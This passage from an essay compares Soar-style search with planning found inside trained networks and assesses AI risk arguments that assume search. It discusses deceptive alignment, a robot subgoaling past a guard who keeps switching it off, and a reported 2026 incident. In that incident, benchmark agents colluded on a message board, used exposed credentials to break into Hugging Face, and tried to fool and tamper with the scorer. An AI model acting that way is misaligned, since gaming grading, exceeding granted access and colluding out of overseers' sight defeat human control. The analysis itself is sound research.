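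Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes when drawn as arrows on the board, and many of these routes led from boxes to targets.

They then tried to change these routes in levels with a short route and a long one, by steering the activations away from the short route and toward the start of the long one. The network moved the player along the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which layer they altered. The same method sent a box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Steering in random directions worked in 4 to 34 percent. The routes therefore affected what the network did. There was weaker evidence that the network evaluated them, mainly examples in which it dropped a blocked route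 or matched the boxes to different targets.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. Sometimes it gained time by walking in a circle, and its plan improved faster while it did. But they found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

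A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a different conclusion by examining the network's weights directly. They found that it plans as follows:

1. It stores routes as maps of the level, with separate maps for each direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction.
2. It starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets, and extends them a few squares at a time until they meet.
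3. Obstacles create negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If a box has two possible routes, each one suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. When they prevented 59 route-storing channels from keeping information between steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

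This network at least roughly meets all three conditions for internal search. It represents alternative routes, gives them values that depend on whether they are blocked, and uses those values to choose between them. But its evaluation is crude because the values do not reflect a route's length, even though the network loses 0.1 points for every step in training. It usually picks the shorter route because the pieces of a shorter route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

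### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, at the line break, before writing the second line, the model had activations for words that rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit". Hanna and Ameisen note that such interventions changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

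The model therefore had a target for the end of the line and wrote toward it. "Habit" was also available, so the model may have had several candidates. But the experiment doesn't show that it compared the lines each word would lead to, which search would require.

Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom works at Anthropic, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also shapes the earlier words to fit. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" instead of "a" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the model with 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Suppressing its activations for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an",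 and strengthening them in smaller models corrected many of their mistakes.

Rhymes require planning further ahead, and the results were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of couplets with a full rhyme. When the researchers replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model used the new sound about 40 percent of the time, so it was planning forward. To test for backward planning, they took lines the model had written with and without the replacement and removed the last word from each. The model completed both kinds of line with the new rhyme about equally often, so it had done little to prepare for that rhyme. It usually wrote much of the line first and returned to the rhyming sound near the end.

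*What's the plan?* (2026) extended the simpler finding to many more models, whose rhymes or answers to questions could be changed by steering. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites a study in which most open models with up to 30 billion parameters kept the information that controlled their plans at the last word of the first line, while Claude had it at the line break. So models that produce similar rhymes may plan them differently.

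All of these language models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the experiments examined a model during a long written chain of reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage more planning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas ordinary training on text gives it the correct text to continue from even when it failed to prepare for a word. But a model that can write out and test alternatives has less need to do so internally. Finding out which effect is stronger would require experiments on current reasoning models.

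### How close is this to problem-space search?

The Sokoban network's method has a lot in common with the search that Newell and Simon described. It works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, drops routes that fail, and uses the local effects of each move. But Soar creates a separate state for each trial move, whereas this network marks all its routes on shared maps of one level without building a complete board for each position. This suits a game in which most moves affect only neighboring squares.

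The method is also much less general than Soar's, which could be applied to any task for which someone supplied states and operators. The Sokoban network can only play Sokoban, though it generalizes well within the game. It trained on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes, but after Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, it solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes. When they later made the weights that extend routes 40 percent stronger, it solved a forty-by-forty level. Leela's look-ahead depends on the type of position, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the Qwen models' planning as "piecemeal" because the models use different mechanisms for different tasks.

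These networks are goal-directed only in a limited sense. The Sokoban network's routes begin at the targets, so the goal is part of how it plans, but nobody can give it a different goal by describing one. People can give a language model almost any goal in words, but the internal goals in these experiments were single words or sounds.

Depth is limited too, because a network has a fixed number of layers. Soar can keep searching until it runs out of time or memory, but Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for every position, however difficult. The Sokoban network can keep refining a plan from one step to the next, although extra time stopped helping after about 16 steps. A language model can extend its computation by writing more text. Later words can use activations from earlier ones, so some of this work may not appear in the text. None of these studies found a language model conducting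 a long search that way.

On this evidence, training can produce real search inside a network, but the clearest case is a specialized method for one game. Leela's network looks ahead and may compare a few lines of play, while the language models mostly choose a word or sound to aim for. None has shown the broad, open-ended search that Soar's designers wanted.

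## Does this history count against AI risk arguments that assume search?

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous describe it as a system that generates possible plans, predicts where they lead and picks the one that scores best. Soar was an attempt to build general intelligence around search, and it stalled, while networks that nobody programmed to search became far more general. Whether this history means the arguments describe the wrong kind of machine depends on how much search they assume, which varies between writers.

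### What the search-centered picture says

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give the most exact version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition doesn't depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

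Training is a search over a network's weights, so the training algorithm is an optimizer. If the network it produces also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective may differ from the one that guided its training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior would not show which until it met a blue door. An agent that seeks red things would still navigate competently but go to the wrong places.

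They also explain why training might produce a searcher. In their toy model, training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit cuts the set of options in half. It can spend *f(x)* of them on making the network able to search, and the network then supplies *x* bits of its own in every situation. The rest go into ready-made responses, spread over *N* situations that each need a different one. The total for each situation is:

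> (P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues leave *f(x)* open. If we suppose that it equals *x²* and that *P* is 10,000, the best division is:

| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from ready-made responses | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

This is Newell's trade-off between preparation and deliberation again. Training works best by preparing a response to each situation when there are few, and by producing a system that searches when there are many. The weak point is the assumption that every situation needs a completely different response. Language models have become general partly because situations have a lot in common, so what a model learns from one text helps with many others.

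Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but noted in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to their work, Abram Demski argued that people use "optimization" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options, get a score for each and output the best. A *control* process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A guided missile might track its target and calculate its course from a formula without comparing any alternatives, in which case it would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A chess program does both, because it searches many lines of play in order to steer a single game. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before they combine the two in this way, and that a controller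 without search could be severely misaligned, though not through a betrayal it had explicitly planned.

For John Wentworth, internal search is also an opportunity. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposes that researchers find the search process inside a trained AI and the AI's own concept of what people want it to aim for, then rewire the search to pursue that. This requires the search to be *retargetable*, meaning it can work toward a different goal. Wentworth concedes that trained AIs may contain no such process, but suggests that an AI without one might not be very dangerous. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he describes a process that mostly breaks problems into subproblems, much as the General Problem Solver did in the 1950s, rather than using brute force.

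Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more gradual case in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with a thermostat, which steers a room's temperature without predicting anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat keeps running the heater indefinitely. They argue that evolution and training push systems from such reflexes toward "a learnable world-model plus a plan-searching engine embodying an outcome evaluator", because planning copes better with new obstacles, just as a driver who knows the street map can find routes that aren't in a memorized list of turns.

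However, in *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering toward certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. They use search to explain how machines come to behave that way, not to define wanting.

### What the critics say

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers could provide all the abilities of a general AI through many services, each with a bounded task, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that training systems on narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely and that a collection of services might still compete with a general system.

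Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that training by reward strengthens whatever computations led to reward in the past, but doesn't usually give an AI the goal of getting reward. This could leave the AI with many separate inclinations that different situations bring out. Such an AI might make plans, but it wouldn't rank every possible outcome by a single standard.

Rohin Shah, replying to Wentworth, argued that a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of its ability lies in how it came up with them. For example, if only one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough, finding it takes about 332 of Hubinger and colleagues' bits, each of which halves the set of plans. Comparing a million plans accounts for about 20 of those bits, so whatever generated the million accounts for the other 312.

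There is evidence that chess masters search very little, but even a small amount of search can determine what a system does. For example, if an AI thinks of honest and dishonest ways to pass a test, one final comparison between them can decide which it uses.

### The argument from history

The argument that Soar's history undermines the search-centered picture can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers built Soar and similar architectures around search.
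2. Those architectures did not reach general intelligence.
3. Networks that learned from data became far more general, although nobody programmed them to search.
4. Therefore, advanced AI will not work mainly by search.
5. Arguments for AI risk assume that it will.
6. Therefore, those arguments fail.

The first premise is true of Soar's design but less true of what Soar did in practice, since its largest application, TacAir-Soar, did hardly any look-ahead. So this history doesn't include a broad, knowledgeable system that searched a lot and still failed.

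The second premise is true, but Soar most likely stalled because it acquired knowledge too slowly. A system with too little knowledge will do badly whatever method it uses, so Soar's failure is weak evidence against its method.

The third premise holds better for the networks than for the agents people build from them, which often try several approaches and discard what fails. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list chain-of-thought reasoning as a search method alongside tree search. That is generous, since a model can write out its reasoning without considering alternatives, but much of what these agents do is search by any ordinary definition. Training is also a search, so it is misleading to say that learning replaced search.

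The fourth step doesn't follow even if we grant all three premises. Soar's failure shows at most that search was not sufficient for general intelligence. Search might still be necessary, or useful enough that developers keep adding it.

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 predictions are a better test than Soar, and the results are mixed. They thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks have since reached grandmaster level without an outside program searching a tree of moves, but the best evidence from inside one shows it looking ahead along only one or a few lines, which is much less than a tree search. They also predicted that networks able to store intermediate results would be more likely to search, and the clearest case so far is indeed a recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

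Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that most networks of their time would not search, since developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it. Developers now let a model write millions of tokens on a single hard problem. By the same reasoning, search should have become more useful, although internal search may be less necessary for a model that can search in writing.

Evidence from Soar, chess masters and language models suggests that general competence comes mostly from stored knowledge, plus a modest amount of search. This makes it less likely that advanced AI will work by comparing a vast number of possible futures, but it could still compare a few well-chosen plans.

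### Does a goal fade when search does?

Soar's prediction that search fades with practice does little to support the argument from history, because a chunk leads the agent to choose a move that an earlier search found to serve the goal. A practiced agent therefore pursues the goal as effectively as before in familiar situations, and in unfamiliar ones it reaches an impasse and searches again. An observer who saw no search could easily underestimate what the agent would do if something blocked its usual route.

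The ability to redirect the agent may fade. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal gave the example of Stockfish, the chess engine. Someone could tell its search to get as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its rules of thumb for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for that. Soar's eight-puzzle chunks avoided this problem because their conditions referred to whatever goal board was in working memory, so they still worked when the goal changed. A chunk with a particular goal built in would stop working. Wentworth's proposal therefore depends on whether a network's learned shortcuts refer to its goal in a general way or have the goal built in, and Shah expects a good deal of them to have it built in.

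### Soar's goals compared with a ranking of outcomes

Soar searched in a different way from the idealized planner in many arguments about risk:

| | Soar in 1987 | A planner that ranks outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a search | An impasse over the next step | Any decision |
| What it compares | Options for one problem space, state or operator | The futures that each plan would lead to |
| The standard | Preferences from separate rules, which can conflict | A single score that applies to every future |
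| What ends a search | The choice above no longer depends on it | No better plan seems worth looking for |

In the eight-puzzle example, Soar stopped comparing moves once it had rated "down" above "left" and "right". It did not check whether "down" began the shortest solution, or whether a bigger computer would help determine that. Nothing in the architecture favored a longer search over a shorter one. This shows that a system can turn any decision into a search without having a ranking of all possible outcomes.

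It is harder to say whether this makes general search safe. Soar left the content of goals to the programmer, who could supply a score for whole outcomes, as when Soar plays a game by minimax. Newer versions also learn estimates of future reward, which brings them closer to the right-hand column.

Local goals can also lead far from the original task. The General Problem Solver's traveler needed a ticket to fly, and would need money to buy the ticket. Suppose a delivery robot sets subgoals in the same way, and a guard keeps switching it off. The robot must stay on to deliver the package, so getting past the guard becomes a subgoal. The robot only needs to represent the guard as an obstacle and have some action that would remove it. It doesn't have to rank all possible futures or value its own survival.

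Soar rarely had such actions. When everything it could try had failed, it halted. Halting is a good response to an impossible task, but Soar ran out of options quickly because programmers had given it so few. Its record therefore shows that a search can end when the options run out, but not that this would restrain a system that can keep inventing new things to try.

Wentworth would retarget only the "outermost call" of a search, because the searches beneath it exist to serve it. Soar would make this kind of oversight easier, since anyone can find its outermost goal by looking at the top of the goal stack, but nobody has found such a stack in a language model.

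### Which arguments need search?

The fifth premise, that arguments for AI risk assume search, is true of some of them:

| Argument | What it requires | If the AI searches little |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finds plans that exploit errors in whatever scores them | Comparing many candidates by that score | Weaker, unless training or outside software does the comparing |
| The AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training | Competence in new situations | Largely unaffected |
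| The AI seeks access or resources, or resists interference, because this helps with most goals | Recognizing useful means and obstacles | Weaker in unfamiliar situations |
| The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop | Foresight about its training and its overseers | Much weaker |

The maze example illustrates the second argument. A collection of reflexes that steers toward red things would go wrong at a blue door just as a searcher would. The fourth argument, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, depends most on planning. A system without foresight could learn a habit of hiding its mistakes, but it would be unlikely to cooperate for months with a later betrayal in mind. However, an agent could do that planning in writing instead of inside the network.

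### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to attack a program through a specified security flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked in the specified way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

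Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the programs. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read a paper about the benchmark, and wrongly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they tried to fool the scorer. They hoped to learn how it worked from records of other runs on Hugging Face. They needed login credentials to see those records, and one agent found some exposed on the internet.

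This chain of subgoals has the same form as the traveler's trip to the airport. Each step removed an obstacle to the one before, and none required ranking all possible outcomes. The agents also searched explicitly. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] assigned others to several approaches, including replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the transcripts and tampering with the grading. METR points out that replacing a target could make a success look legitimate but could not hide that an agent had already seen its flag.

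In other ways the agents were unlike an ideal planner. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

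Some agents ran experiments on themselves that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. A system that cared only about its own score wouldn't usually do that, although several of these agents had already concluded that their chances were close to zero. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering, yet the same agent had found the stolen credentials and a way into Hugging Face's servers. This mix of motives fits Turner's account of separate inclinations better than it fits a single ranking of outcomes.

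The patchwork did not make the agents safe. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but rarely held back because of it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 percent joined in.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. This is nearly right, but the assignment included a rule about which flaw to use, and the agents spent enormous effort getting around it. They pursued a passing score instead of the task as stated. This resembles the maze with red doors because pursuing either goal usually leads to the same behavior on solvable tasks, but not on impossible ones. METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

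The case is strong evidence that persistently pursuing a task-level goal can cause serious harm, but much weaker evidence for the argument about long-term deception. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. METR also found no attempt to alert a person, although a few agents considered it.

METR's evidence consists of messages, actions and written reasoning. Its investigators couldn't run the research model or examine its activations, so they couldn't tell whether it searched internally. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol may have presented the agents too charitably. These limits affect conclusions about motives much more than the basic facts of the break-in.

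The incident also shows that giving a general model a small task is not enough to keep it bounded. Each agent had a narrow assignment, a limited budget and its own sandbox. This doesn't refute Drexler's hope that bounded tasks would keep AI systems bounded, because he had in mind separate services that would not act as general agents.

### Does internal search separate agents from tools?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition could be used to distinguish agents from tools. A system that searches internally using an explicit objective would count as an agent, and anything else would be a tool. This distinction is appealing because researchers might be able to inspect a network and recognize an agent before it did any harm.

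But this test misclassifies some systems. Stockfish searches far more thoroughly than anyone has shown a language model to do internally, yet it does nothing to stop a person from switching it off mid-game. A household robot's route-finder also searches. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly acted as agents, whether or not their networks searched internally.

The answer also depends on what one counts as part of the system. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained rates one move at a time, and the program around it compares the moves. Similarly, a language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone puts it in a loop with tools. Someone who inspected only the network would miss what the surrounding program adds.

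It isn't clear what inspectors should look for. *Searching for Search* argues that some programs are clearly search, but that when we try to describe the broader class of computation that worries us, "we don't even know what 'search' is". Newell and Simon had the same difficulty in 1976, when they counted solving a simple equation as search even though the solver never tried an alternative. Taufeeque and his colleagues reached different conclusions, a year apart, about similar Sokoban networks.

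Yudkowsky and Soares describe an older test that looks at behavior instead. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre wrote about a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check. Whenever he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked again, up to forty times. But in another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. This second wasp's behavior looks more goal-directed because she changed her method when it stopped working. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she may only have been following a more flexible set of rules, but the test measures how well she gets past an obstacle, whatever the mechanism.

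For AI systems, the obstacles that matter most are the limits people set. A tester can block an agent's usual method, make its task impossible or tell it to stop, and see whether it gives up, asks for help or finds a way around. The agents at Hugging Face would have failed such a test. But testers can't try every obstacle in advance, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Evidence of internal search would help here, even though internal search can't define an agent, because a system that compares plans as it runs can produce one that its testers never saw.
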